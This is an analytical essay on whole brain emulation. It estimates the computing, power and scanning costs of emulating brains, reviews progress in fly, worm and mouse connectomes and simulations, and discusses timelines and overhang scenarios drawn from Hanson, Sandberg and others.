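| H100-equivalents per copy | Rent per hour of clock time | Multiple of the wage, at real time | Multiple of the wage, at 5 × real time |
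| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 | 80 |
| 55,000 | $110,000 | 550 | 110 |

Memory bandwidth will probably keep early copies well below five times real time, so the last column is optimistic. The comparison also favours the emulation because an employer doesn't pay an hourly professional to sleep, while a copy that sleeps as its original did would still occupy its chips.

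Owning the hardware would be cheaper than renting it. Epoch AI's model gives about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment. Over four years of constant use, that is $1.08 an hour before electricity and staff, roughly half the cost of renting. A real-time copy would still be at least 50 times as expensive as the person it was copied from, even with most of its synapses deleted.

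These prices would be too high for ordinary office work, but they could be acceptable for a handful of copies run as a scientific project or for work that only one particular person could do. The first copies will probably be of that kind, so their number may depend more on research budgets than on the size of the world's stock of hardware.

Emulations compare less favorably with AI systems than with people, because AI systems run on the same chips. A leading AI model takes roughly 8 to 16 H100s per running instance, so the 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances. If future models need 100 chips per instance, the same chips could run 200.

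The gap is wider for a single piece of work. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated person who took three hours to write the same memo would use $120,000 of computing, over a million times as much. The difference is smaller for a memo that needs research, but an AI agent that used a million tokens reading and drafting would still cost $10 to $30, thousands of times less than the emulation.

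AI companies are also short of chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. While this lasts, anyone who wants to run emulations must outbid AI companies that get far more saleable work from each chip, so assuming that emulations would get even 1% of the stock seems generous.

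### Electricity

The five largest data centres use between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent, depending on their chips. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% across the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. A copy running on 20,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need 21 to 33 megawatts of capacity, and one running on 55,000 would need 58 to 91. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, at least a million times less.

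These figures are capacities, and actual use would be lower. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically average 60 to 80% of capacity, and the processors in an event-driven emulation would be idle much of the time. Electricity would be a small part of the cost. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 33 megawatts costs $3,300 an hour, compared with $40,000 an hour to rent the chips.

Power matters more for the total number of copies. Running emulations on all 40 million H100-equivalents would take about 50 gigawatts at full capacity, nearly five times New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Most of that supply exists, because the chips are already running. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the present draw of AI computing at tens of gigawatts. Emulations would need new power stations only if they ran on additional chips instead of chips taken from AI.

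### Hundreds of copies and hundreds of millions of digital minds

Forecasts of "digital minds" give much larger numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) concludes that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and that computing is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number. The 95% interval covers several orders of magnitude. These figures are compatible with a few hundred emulations on today's hardware, because Shiller is not counting emulations.

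A digital mind in this sense is an AI system with enough of five observable traits:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in an open-ended environment, real or virtual
- the ability to learn and develop
- general intelligence or creativity

A system can qualify without all five traits, and it needn't be conscious or resemble a brain internally. Some of Shiller's analyses also weight systems by how strongly they show the traits. Each trait scores 1 to 3, and the weight is the total squared, divided by 225, so a system with a total of 10 counts for 44% of one with the full 15. A faithful emulation of a person would presumably score 15, but so might a well-designed AI companion, which would need far less computing power.

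Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first adds up the likely demand for each type of product, such as virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. The second projects the supply of AI chips, assumes a share for digital minds and converts that share into a number of individuals. The second method has the same form as the counting formula for emulations, but uses a much lower figure for the computation each mind needs.

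Shiller also uses a different unit, counting individuals by their relationships with users, so one model on one group of chips could count as a hundred virtual friends if it served a hundred people. As a rough illustration, 40 million H100-equivalents could run 2.5 to 5 million instances of a leading AI model at 8 to 16 chips each. If each instance served a hundred users as a separate companion to each, there would be 250 to 500 million digital minds on the same hardware that could run 730 emulations.

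Emulations can't share hardware nearly as much as an AI model's users can. Those users share one set of stored weights, and each conversation adds comparatively little memory. Copies of one person start with the same wiring, but their synapses change separately from the first second. A copy that learns needs roughly 26 bytes per synapse, and only the 4 that identify the receiving neuron stay the same for long, so sharing them among many copies would save about 15% of the memory.

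Counting by relationship also includes individuals who are idle, such as a virtual friend whose user is asleep. A similar count of emulations would include paused copies, which need storage but no chips. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a copy of 4,400 terabytes costs $88,000 a month, which is less than the cost of running it for an hour on 55,000 chips. Many more emulated people could therefore exist than are running at any moment.

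## How far scanning and modelling are from ready

The AI chips already in use could probably hold several hundred emulations, if a fairly simple model of neurons is enough. But nobody has a scan or a working model to load onto them. The largest brain anyone has finished mapping is a fruit fly's, and no computer model yet reproduces the full behaviour of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

### Slicing, swelling and tracing

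A scan has to show every synapse and let software trace each nerve fibre from end to end. The thinnest fibres are only tens of nanometres wide, so researchers aim for a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart.

Researchers usually scan brains with an electron microscope. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software then aligns the pictures and traces the neurons through them. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges several neurons into one, and people have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. The greyscale pictures also show a cell's shape but very little about its chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has.

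*Expansion microscopy* enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians infuse it with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that it swells evenly in all directions. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each dimension and reached a resolution of 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth with a light microscope. Antibodies can also mark particular proteins in expanded tissue, and another team has made more than 20 proteins visible in one specimen this way. At 16-fold expansion, a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about five cubic metres of gel.

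Both methods destroy the brain. If a team later learns that it should have stained for one more protein, it can't go back. Modellers therefore need to know what an emulation requires before anyone scans a particular person.

### The maps finished so far

| Nervous system | Neurons | State of the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | first finished in 1986, about ten more since |
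| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | finished, published October 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | finished, published September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | about 100,000 | imaged several times, proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | traced by software, about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | traced by software, 104 neurons fully proofread |

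The female fly's map comes from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and trained volunteers corrected the software's tracing. The male fly's map first appeared in the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025). This map is the first to join an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs.

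The male map took 44 person-years of labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron. The female map took 33 person-years of proofreading, or about 28 minutes per neuron. A 2018 pilot project needed far more, at 11 hours per neuron, but the labour per neuron doesn't seem to have fallen from the female map to the male one.

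The full cost of mapping a neuron, including imaging, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Human neurons would cost much more at today's rates because they are larger and have more branches. Imaging time depends on volume, and a human brain has 22 million times the volume of the male fly's nervous system but about 500,000 times as many neurons.

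### The cost of a mouse and of a human

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading. It thought the work could take up to 17 years, and twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five of those years. These figures come from Schons's summary in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

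Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. His optimism rests partly on expansion microscopy and partly on two ways to reduce proofreading:

- PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, learned from thousands of corrected neurons what a real neuron looks like, and rejects implausible merges by itself. Schons says that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.
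- E11 Bio, a nonprofit, gives each neuron a random combination of 18 marker proteins, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell even across a gap. In a test on mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

The second method would be hard to use on a person. E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver the genes for its protein markers to neurons, which then make the proteins, so the brain has to be treated while it is alive.

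Even an 80-fold reduction in proofreading labour isn't nearly enough for a human brain. Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread. Dividing that by 80 gives half an hour, about the time a fly neuron takes now. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 21 million person-years. The real figure would be lower, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, but software would still have to do almost all of the proofreading.

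Imaging a human brain would also be an enormous job. The table scales up four rates from a mouse brain (500 cubic millimetres) or a smaller sample to a human brain (1.2 million cubic millimetres).

| Method | Rate it assumes | Microscope-years for a human brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscopy, Wellcome estimate | a mouse brain takes 20 microscopes five years | 240,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Zanichelli and colleagues | a mouse brain takes 40 to 50 microscopes five years | 480,000 to 600,000 |
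| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 0.001 mm³ takes 6.5 hours | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 56 times the demonstrated rate | 16,000 |

Electron microscopy of a human brain would cost $480 to $720 billion at Wellcome's imaging cost per cubic millimetre. The far cheaper estimate in the last row assumes the speed of ExA-SPIM, an existing microscope that costs $175,000 to $250,000. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 of them, at a cost of $2.8 to $4 billion before staff, chemicals and data storage. But nobody has yet combined that speed with the necessary resolution. ExA-SPIM currently resolves about 250 nanometres after expansion, more than ten times too coarse. Extra rounds of staining would also multiply the imaging time.

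Storing the images of a human brain would be expensive but manageable. The best compression method that Zanichelli and colleagues cite shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the total to about 16 to 22 million terabytes. Storing that much in the cloud at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $4 to $5 billion a year.

Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, assuming automated proofreading. He multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000 because a human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons. But it has 2,400 times the volume, so $100 billion is probably too low unless microscopes become cheaper or faster. Scanning is still a better-defined problem than modelling. The method already works on small brains, and most of the remaining work is making it faster and cheaper.

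### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal is delayed, and how readily each neuron fires. Two neurons with identical shapes can respond differently because they have different ion channels, which don't show up in electron microscope images.

Some signals don't travel through the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023), cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

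Recordings of living brains can supply some of the missing information, but they usually can't determine a model's parameters on their own. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A might be driving B, or a third neuron might be driving both, with a longer delay to B. These two models give different predictions for what happens if A goes silent. Even when the wiring is known, a weak synapse onto an excitable neuron can have the same effect as a strong synapse onto a sluggish one. To tell such cases apart, experimenters have to interfere with the circuit, for example by switching A off.

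The recordings are also far from complete. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect single spikes. The largest recording in mice covers about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain, sampled twice a second. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can record individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect full recordings of any mammal's brain in the foreseeable future.

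Adding more recordings of the same kind improves predictions only slowly. Simeon and colleagues (2024), cited in the same report, trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Predicting 180 steps ahead, about two minutes, would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

For a mammal, modellers will therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their shape and chemistry. The plan is to learn the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and apply it to larger ones. Some evidence suggests this could work. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it to detect motion in film clips. They didn't fit it to recordings of neurons, yet its neurons developed some of the response patterns of real ones, including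 a preference for particular directions of movement. The success might not carry over to the rest of the brain, because researchers already knew what that circuit was for and could train the model on the same task.

### The worm after forty years

Researchers still can't faithfully emulate *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 300 neurons, even though White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing by hand. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, has one that can zigzag towards a chemical. It includes 136 of the neurons in considerable detail, but its makers had electrical measurements to check only five of them. They adjusted the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled recordings. Neither model reproduces the worm's ability to learn, and no simulation that Zanichelli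 and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the worm relies on heavily.

Lack of computing power can't explain this. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Modern hardware could run a far more detailed model of the worm. The worm has only about 5,000 synapses, so even at level 6 of the 2008 roadmap, which includes small molecules, simulating it would take about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than one H100 provides. Modellers lack the measurements to fill in such a model.

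The worm is probably harder to emulate than its size suggests. Many of its neurons don't fire spikes, its body bends so much that its cells are hard to track with software, and the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons. Research on emulating it has also had little funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and a 2023 proposal to test every neuron in the worm would need thousands of hours of experiments. The lack of a faithful worm emulation after forty years shows that a connectome alone isn't enough, however much computing is available, but it doesn't prove that emulation takes forty years of serious effort.

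### Flies that play video games

Simulations of the fruit fly have produced better results. Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly's map, using the same simple integrate-and-fire model for all of them. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. They chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

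Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model got 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming right with only that one number adjusted. This is strong evidence that wiring determines much of what these circuits do. But the model is still far from a whole fly. Its neurons are silent until the experimenter stimulates them, it can't learn, and it models no effects of neuromodulators beyond simple excitation and inhibition. Fly brains are also wired very similarly to one another, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning.

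The release of the male fly's map led to much more dramatic claims. Programmers connected it to video games, and *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the model could run Doom and play Super Mario 64. Others posted videos of a fly brain playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and controlling a robot.

Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations lack a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song, couldn't play others and barely used its visual input. Some projects trained a separate, flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could learn the game without the connectome. Others adjusted the strengths of the connectome's own connections until the output was good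 enough, so those strengths reflected the game more than the fly. In both cases Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point".

A simple check would be to shuffle the fly's connections at random and train the system again. If it played just as well, its performance would be evidence about the training method rather than the fly's brain. A real emulation should also behave like a fly without being trained on the task, including in situations its makers never tested.

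### Learning is the least understood part

None of these models changes with experience the way a living brain does. Neuroscientists have understood in outline for decades how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days.

The main difficulty in modelling how synapses change is measuring the change. To find the rule a synapse follows, a researcher needs to know its state before and after, and the signals that reached it in between. The methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so they capture each brain at only one moment. Researchers can follow living neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in an animal. The existing rules come mostly from laboratory experiments with artificial patterns of stimulation, and may not hold for natural activity.

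Slow changes also depend on chemistry that most models omit. Sleep loss, stress hormones and common drugs affect memory, some through the production of new proteins. A model with slightly wrong rules for these changes might seem normal for an hour but drift from the original person over weeks, somewhat as people change on long-term medication.

One way forward is to grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them in a controlled way, then chemically fix them and examine their molecules. Each experiment gives one data point. At $100 per experiment, a million data points would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which of these amounts of data is closer to what an emulation needs. Either way, it would be mostly a one-time cost.

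### When emulation might arrive

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. They found very few datasets that combine activity and wiring from the same animal, and most of those lack molecular data. The evidence is strongest for insects, because one graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. Hardware also matters for mammals, but existing data centres are large enough for models no more detailed than those in the 2025 report.

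Schons gives dates and budgets, which he describes as optimistic:

| Emulation | Cost | Date | Allowance for error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly or larval zebrafish | about $100 million | three to eight years from 2026 | none given |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

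The dates come from conversations with experts and from technology trends, and each depends on success with smaller brains. With the full allowance for error, a human emulation could arrive as late as the 2090s. The budget for a human emulation is below his estimate of $100 billion for a human connectome at current prices, so it depends on scanning getting considerably cheaper.

Schons's forecast is also for something easier than copying a person. He expects the first human model to combine data from many brains and to lack any one person's memories and personality. Emulating a particular person would come later, and he doesn't say when. If he is right, the first true emulation will probably arrive in the second half of the century unless something speeds up the research.

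### If the model needs finer detail

Computing could easily be the last requirement met instead if an emulation has to track the chemistry inside neurons, at levels 6 to 9 of the roadmap. One real-time copy would then need between 3,700 and 370 million times the usable arithmetic of all existing AI chips. On the roadmap's commodity price trend, which has been accurate so far, a billion dollars would buy enough hardware for one copy at level 6 in about 2068 and at level 9 in about 2100.

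Schons says a model might need hundreds of different molecular labels to predict a neuron's activity. But as with silent synapses, the model might not have to simulate those molecules, even if the scan has to record them.

Levels 6 to 9 would also make scanning and modelling harder. A scan would have to measure many more proteins than the 20 or so that expansion microscopy has shown in one specimen, and modellers would need rules for how they all interact. Still, scanning would need perhaps ten or a hundred times as many labels, while computing would have to grow by a factor of at least thousands. Long before anyone attempts to emulate a human, work on small animals could show whether a model must include the chemistry. If a worm or fly model works only when it does, computing will probably be what delays human emulation.

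### What AI can speed up

Advanced AI could change these dates because much of the work is digital. If software could do all the proofreading, for example, the Wellcome estimate for a mouse would fall from $7–21 billion to the $200–300 million that imaging costs. The schedule would shrink much less, from as much as 17 years to the five that imaging takes.

AI could also help with modelling by fitting parameters, proposing learning rules and choosing the most informative experiments. It might replace some experiments with detailed simulations of the molecules in a synapse. But Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because its dozens of steps depend on each other and brain emulation is "fundamentally not a digital process". Tissue takes time to absorb chemicals, swell and take up stain, however good the software is.

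More equipment can shorten some of the physical work. Imaging a mouse brain would take five years with 20 electron microscopes but could take one year with 100. But someone would first have to build the microscopes, and some steps can't run in parallel. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature before an experiment can start. The team would have to test its methods on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain, and preparing the human brain would take several weeks even with unlimited staff. These steps might take about six months in total if everything worked the first time. More than a year is more likely, even with AI that is better than people at all the intellectual work.

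Chip production would continue during that time. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if each copy needs 55,000 H100-equivalents, a one-year delay would raise the number of copies the stock could run from about 730 to 1,800. AI that could solve the modelling problem would also need many chips itself, and would give companies a strong reason to build them faster.

If emulation came by a slower route, even more hardware would probably be available when it arrived. If it arrived in 2048 and the world's AI hardware had the same total value as today, the roadmap's commodity trend would give about 2,700 times as much arithmetic, enough for 2 million copies. Memory might keep the number lower. If it grew only as fast as it has in the largest supercomputers since 2004, there would be enough for about 400,000 copies by 2046. Both figures assume that the model needs no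 more detail than the 2025 report's more complex one. At level 6, even 2,700 times today's arithmetic would be slightly too little to run a single copy in real time.

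## What follows if computing, scanning or modelling arrives last

The figure of two million copies on arrival applies if computing was ready decades before the scan or the model. If affordable hardware comes last, emulation probably begins with a single copy, and perhaps a slow one. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society run by emulations, Hanson (2016) separates three cases. The change is expected and broad if computers are last, expected but narrow if scans are last, and unexpected and narrow if models of brain cells are last. Hanson presumably uses "broad" and "narrow" to describe how many firms, places and scanned people take part at the start.

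### An argument first made about AI

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out much of the reasoning behind these cases for AI rather than brain emulation. Their 2010 paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examines several AI researchers' argument that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because computing power beyond the human brain's will be cheap within a few decades and the necessary software will follow within two more decades.

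The doubtful step is the one from cheap hardware to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He blamed serial bottlenecks, meaning ideas and experiments that have to come one after another. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand do in ten. (AI has since advanced largely through more computing, so this claim looks weaker for AI than it did in 2010.)

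Sandberg then reasoned that if hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and more copies can run only when more chips are available. If software is scarce, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so many copies can run as soon as those ideas are found. He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive both late and smoothly.

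Sandberg discussed brains only at the end of the post, where he wrote that an overhang could also occur with emulations if neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle. He suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce.

The comparison with AI software is imperfect because brain modellers mainly lack experimental data, not algorithms (*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, 2025). A hundred laboratories can study a hundred types of synapse at the same time, so money should speed up modelling more reliably than it would speed up a search for one insight. Outsiders can also see how much of the data exists. If modelling is the last of the three to be ready, the arrival of emulation should therefore be easier to foresee than a breakthrough in AI software.

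### If computing is last

If computing arrives last, scanning and modelling already work and only the price of hardware prevents human emulation. The world gets plenty of warning, because on the roadmap's commodity price trend a mouse emulation becomes affordable 19 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation about five years before. Anyone can use these earlier emulations to estimate when a human one will become affordable.

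James Miller described such an arrival in a 2008 blog debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his example, a group with $300 million rents off-peak computing instead of buying it. If a thousand hours are enough to prove that the emulation works, the group can use about $3 billion of hardware for that time. Miller guessed that the first copy might think at a tenth of human speed, so it would experience about four days before the money ran out.

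Miller's numbers remain plausible. At $2 per chip-hour, $300 million would rent 150,000 H100s for a thousand hours, and buying that many would cost about $4 billion. He expected the first successful emulation to lose money and its backers to pay for the prestige. He thought cheap copies would follow years later, but that people would start preparing for them at once and governments might spend trillions of dollars on crash programmes.

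If computing arrives last, the "first day" of emulation is slightly artificial, because a team with enough memory to hold the model can run it at a hundredth of real time long before it has the processing power to run it in real time. Since scanning would already work, there may also be more scanned people than running copies, and a team with hardware for one copy could run several people in turn.

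Rivals would be close behind the leader. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, a project with 70% of the leader's budget can afford its first copy one year later, and a project with half the budget about two years later. In the same debate, Hanson also estimates a lead of about a year, but for different reasons. He expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and he doubts there are many different ways to emulate a brain. He also expects that news of one success would bring in enormous investment and that technical information would leak.

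After that, the number of copies a fixed budget can pay for grows tenfold in 6.4 years as computing gets cheaper. This is the gradual arrival that Sandberg had in mind.

If computing arrives last, whether the number of emulations grows gradually depends on whether computing is scarce worldwide or only for the first project. If the first copy takes every chip in the largest data centre on Earth, no other site can run one in real time, so a second copy has to wait for construction. If the first copy instead uses up the project's budget of a billion dollars, which buys about 38,000 H100-equivalents at today's prices, there is still enough hardware elsewhere for many more. The world's AI chips are worth about a trillion dollars, so they could run roughly a thousand such copies.

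In that case, price limits how many emulations run. Renting 38,000 chips costs $76,000 an hour, and few people would pay that for one person's work. As Hanson says in the debate, a copy that costs more than any human wage has little direct value. But a government that wanted a thousand copies for its own reasons, and could commandeer the chips, wouldn't have to wait for prices to fall.

### Making copies cheaper after the first success

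A stronger reason to doubt a gradual start is that the first emulation may be far more detailed than necessary. Hanson expects the first team to aim for as much fidelity as it can manage, because one missing feature could ruin the result. Once an emulation works, the team can simplify it step by step, checking after each change that it is still sane. He predicts that the team will quickly reduce the computation required by several orders of magnitude, and that further reductions will then be much harder to find.

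Two attendees at the 2007 Oxford workshop also expected emulations to become less detailed, from including elements of levels 8 and 9 (protein complexes) at first to using mostly level 4 or 5 later. By the roadmap's figures, this would reduce the computing power needed from 10^27–10^30 FLOP/s to 10^18–10^22 FLOP/s, or by 5 to 12 orders of magnitude.

The number of copies would rise by less than that, because the memory each copy needs falls by only 4 to 5 orders of magnitude, from 10^8–10^9 terabytes to about 10^4. A machine just large enough for one copy at level 8 could hold 10,000 copies at level 5. It would have enough computing power for 100,000, but the excess could only make the 10,000 run faster.

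The saving also grows slowly if some part of the brain is hard to simplify. The table starts with a machine that can barely run one copy at level 8 and shows what happens as the team moves more of the brain to level 5.

| Share of the brain still at level 8 | Copies the arithmetic allows | Copies the memory allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all of it | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 910 |
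| none | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Simplifying 99% of the brain would let hardware that could run one emulation run a hundred. Most of the possible gain comes from simplifying the last 1%, where detail presumably matters most.

An arrival at level 8 would also be compute-limited only in a narrow sense. On the commodity trend, a billion dollars buys enough computing power for level 8 in about 2081, but enough for level 5 in about 2049. If level 5 turns out to be sufficient, the team will have waited three decades for hardware because modellers didn't know which details they could leave out. The overhang would already exist when the first copy started running, and modellers could turn it into more copies as fast as they learned to simplify the emulation, however slowly chips improved.

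Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate, doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how the emulated mind works. He added that anyone who understood the mind that well could also upgrade it, which would matter more than the gain in efficiency.

This objection is strong against saving computation by reorganising how the brain computes, but weaker against saving it by leaving out detail. To replace the chemistry of a synapse with one number, a modeller only needs to show that the synapse's output stays the same. That takes the kind of local knowledge Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation requires anyway. They also expect a working emulation to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Researchers could save its state, change one type of synapse, and rerun the same ten seconds repeatedly. They can't do this with a living brain,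 so simplification should become much easier after the first working emulation.

Ordinary code optimisation makes a program run faster without changing its results. A team short of computing has a strong incentive to do this work early, and can test it on emulations of a mouse or a small piece of cortex. Most of the easy gains should therefore have been made by the time the first human emulation runs.

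*Distillation* might save much more computation. The researchers run the emulation, record what it does, and train a neural network that needs less computation to do the same. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they can train a separate network on the spikes entering and leaving each one, which provides a great deal of data. If it doesn't, they can train only on the emulation's speech and actions, which carry far less information per hour.

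A distilled network could probably match a person's responses over the next few seconds, but matching how that person's beliefs and memories develop over years is much harder. The training data has to cover long periods, and a year of experience on 55,000 H100s costs about $960 million at today's rents. Testing is also expensive, because two full copies of a person will drift apart through noise alone. Researchers have to check whether the distilled version drifts further from the full copies than those copies drift from each other, so every serious test requires running at least two full copies for a year.

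A network trained only on behaviour is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, not an emulation. If people accept such networks as copies, the number of copies could become very large, but they would not count as emulations.

The law could also limit experiments of this sort. Yudkowsky objected that cutting corners on a working emulation involves harming and killing people. Hanson replied that an emulated volunteer could agree to it. A country that gave copies the rights of patients in a medical trial would get its savings later than one that didn't.

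### If scanning is last

If scanning arrives last, the model already works on mice and perhaps monkeys, and hardware is plentiful, but nobody has yet imaged a whole human brain in enough detail. Outsiders would have better warning than in the other cases, because the remaining work is industrial. Even once fast microscopes reach the necessary resolution, scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 of them. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and outsiders could use the number of microscopes to estimate when it would finish.

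When the scan is finished, the owners of the hardware can run as many copies as they choose, but all of them will be copies of one person. Although more copies need only chips, adding another person takes another 16,000 microscope-years and, since Hanson expects the early scans to be destructive, someone willing to die. He thinks the first people scanned will be at the peak of their careers, because a copy of an experienced worker can earn money immediately, and that later projects will prefer young people, who can learn more.

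The small number of scanned people could limit the number of copies. Hanson argues that wages for emulations fall to within about four times the cost of their hardware once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and emulation makers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to the emulated minds. Scanning 1,000 people would take 16 million microscope-years, or 1.6 million microscopes working for ten years. The microscopes alone would cost $280 to $400 billion at current prices. Until there is real competition, the owner of the only scan may earn more by running a few copies at a high price than by filling every available chip.

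A population of one person's copies is also fragile. The copies start with the same skills, though they can train in different fields, and they share the same hidden faults in the scan. If the original person would refuse the work, all the copies might refuse it too. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Shulman suggested that a project would select people for loyalty as well as ability, then keep their copies loyal by regularly returning them to saved states. Hanson doubted that copies of one person would cooperate so well, noting how often twins fight.

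Success in animals might shorten the wait. Once a monkey emulation worked, investors would know that a human one would need only microscopes and labour. They could pay for the scan within a few years, which would leave less time for an overhang to build up.

### If modelling is last

If modelling arrives last, emulation will look less promising beforehand than if computing or scanning does. Complete scans of human brains might sit in storage for years while every attempt to run them fails, or produces something that talks for a minute and then malfunctions. Once modellers find the missing rules, the same rules should work for every scan that recorded the right details, so emulations of many different people could start running within weeks.

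That seems to contradict Hanson's description of this case as narrow. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, come closer to the opposite conclusion, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them because this increases the initial population of emulations. They call this prediction weak and dependent on the scenario. They also think slower computers would be safer, so the larger population they have in mind probably comes from more scans, not more hardware.

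Both descriptions could be right. If one team found the rules and kept them secret, few people would own the first emulations, even though the stored scans might come from hundreds of people.

Scans from before the breakthrough may be unusable, because their makers may not have stained for a protein that the model turns out to require. Unsliced brains in chemical storage don't have this problem, but somebody still has to scan them. Storing a full set of images in the cloud also costs $4 to $5 billion a year at current prices, compared with about $1 million for the 4,400 terabytes of a finished model. If a project deletes the images to save money, it can't search them later for the features a new theory requires.

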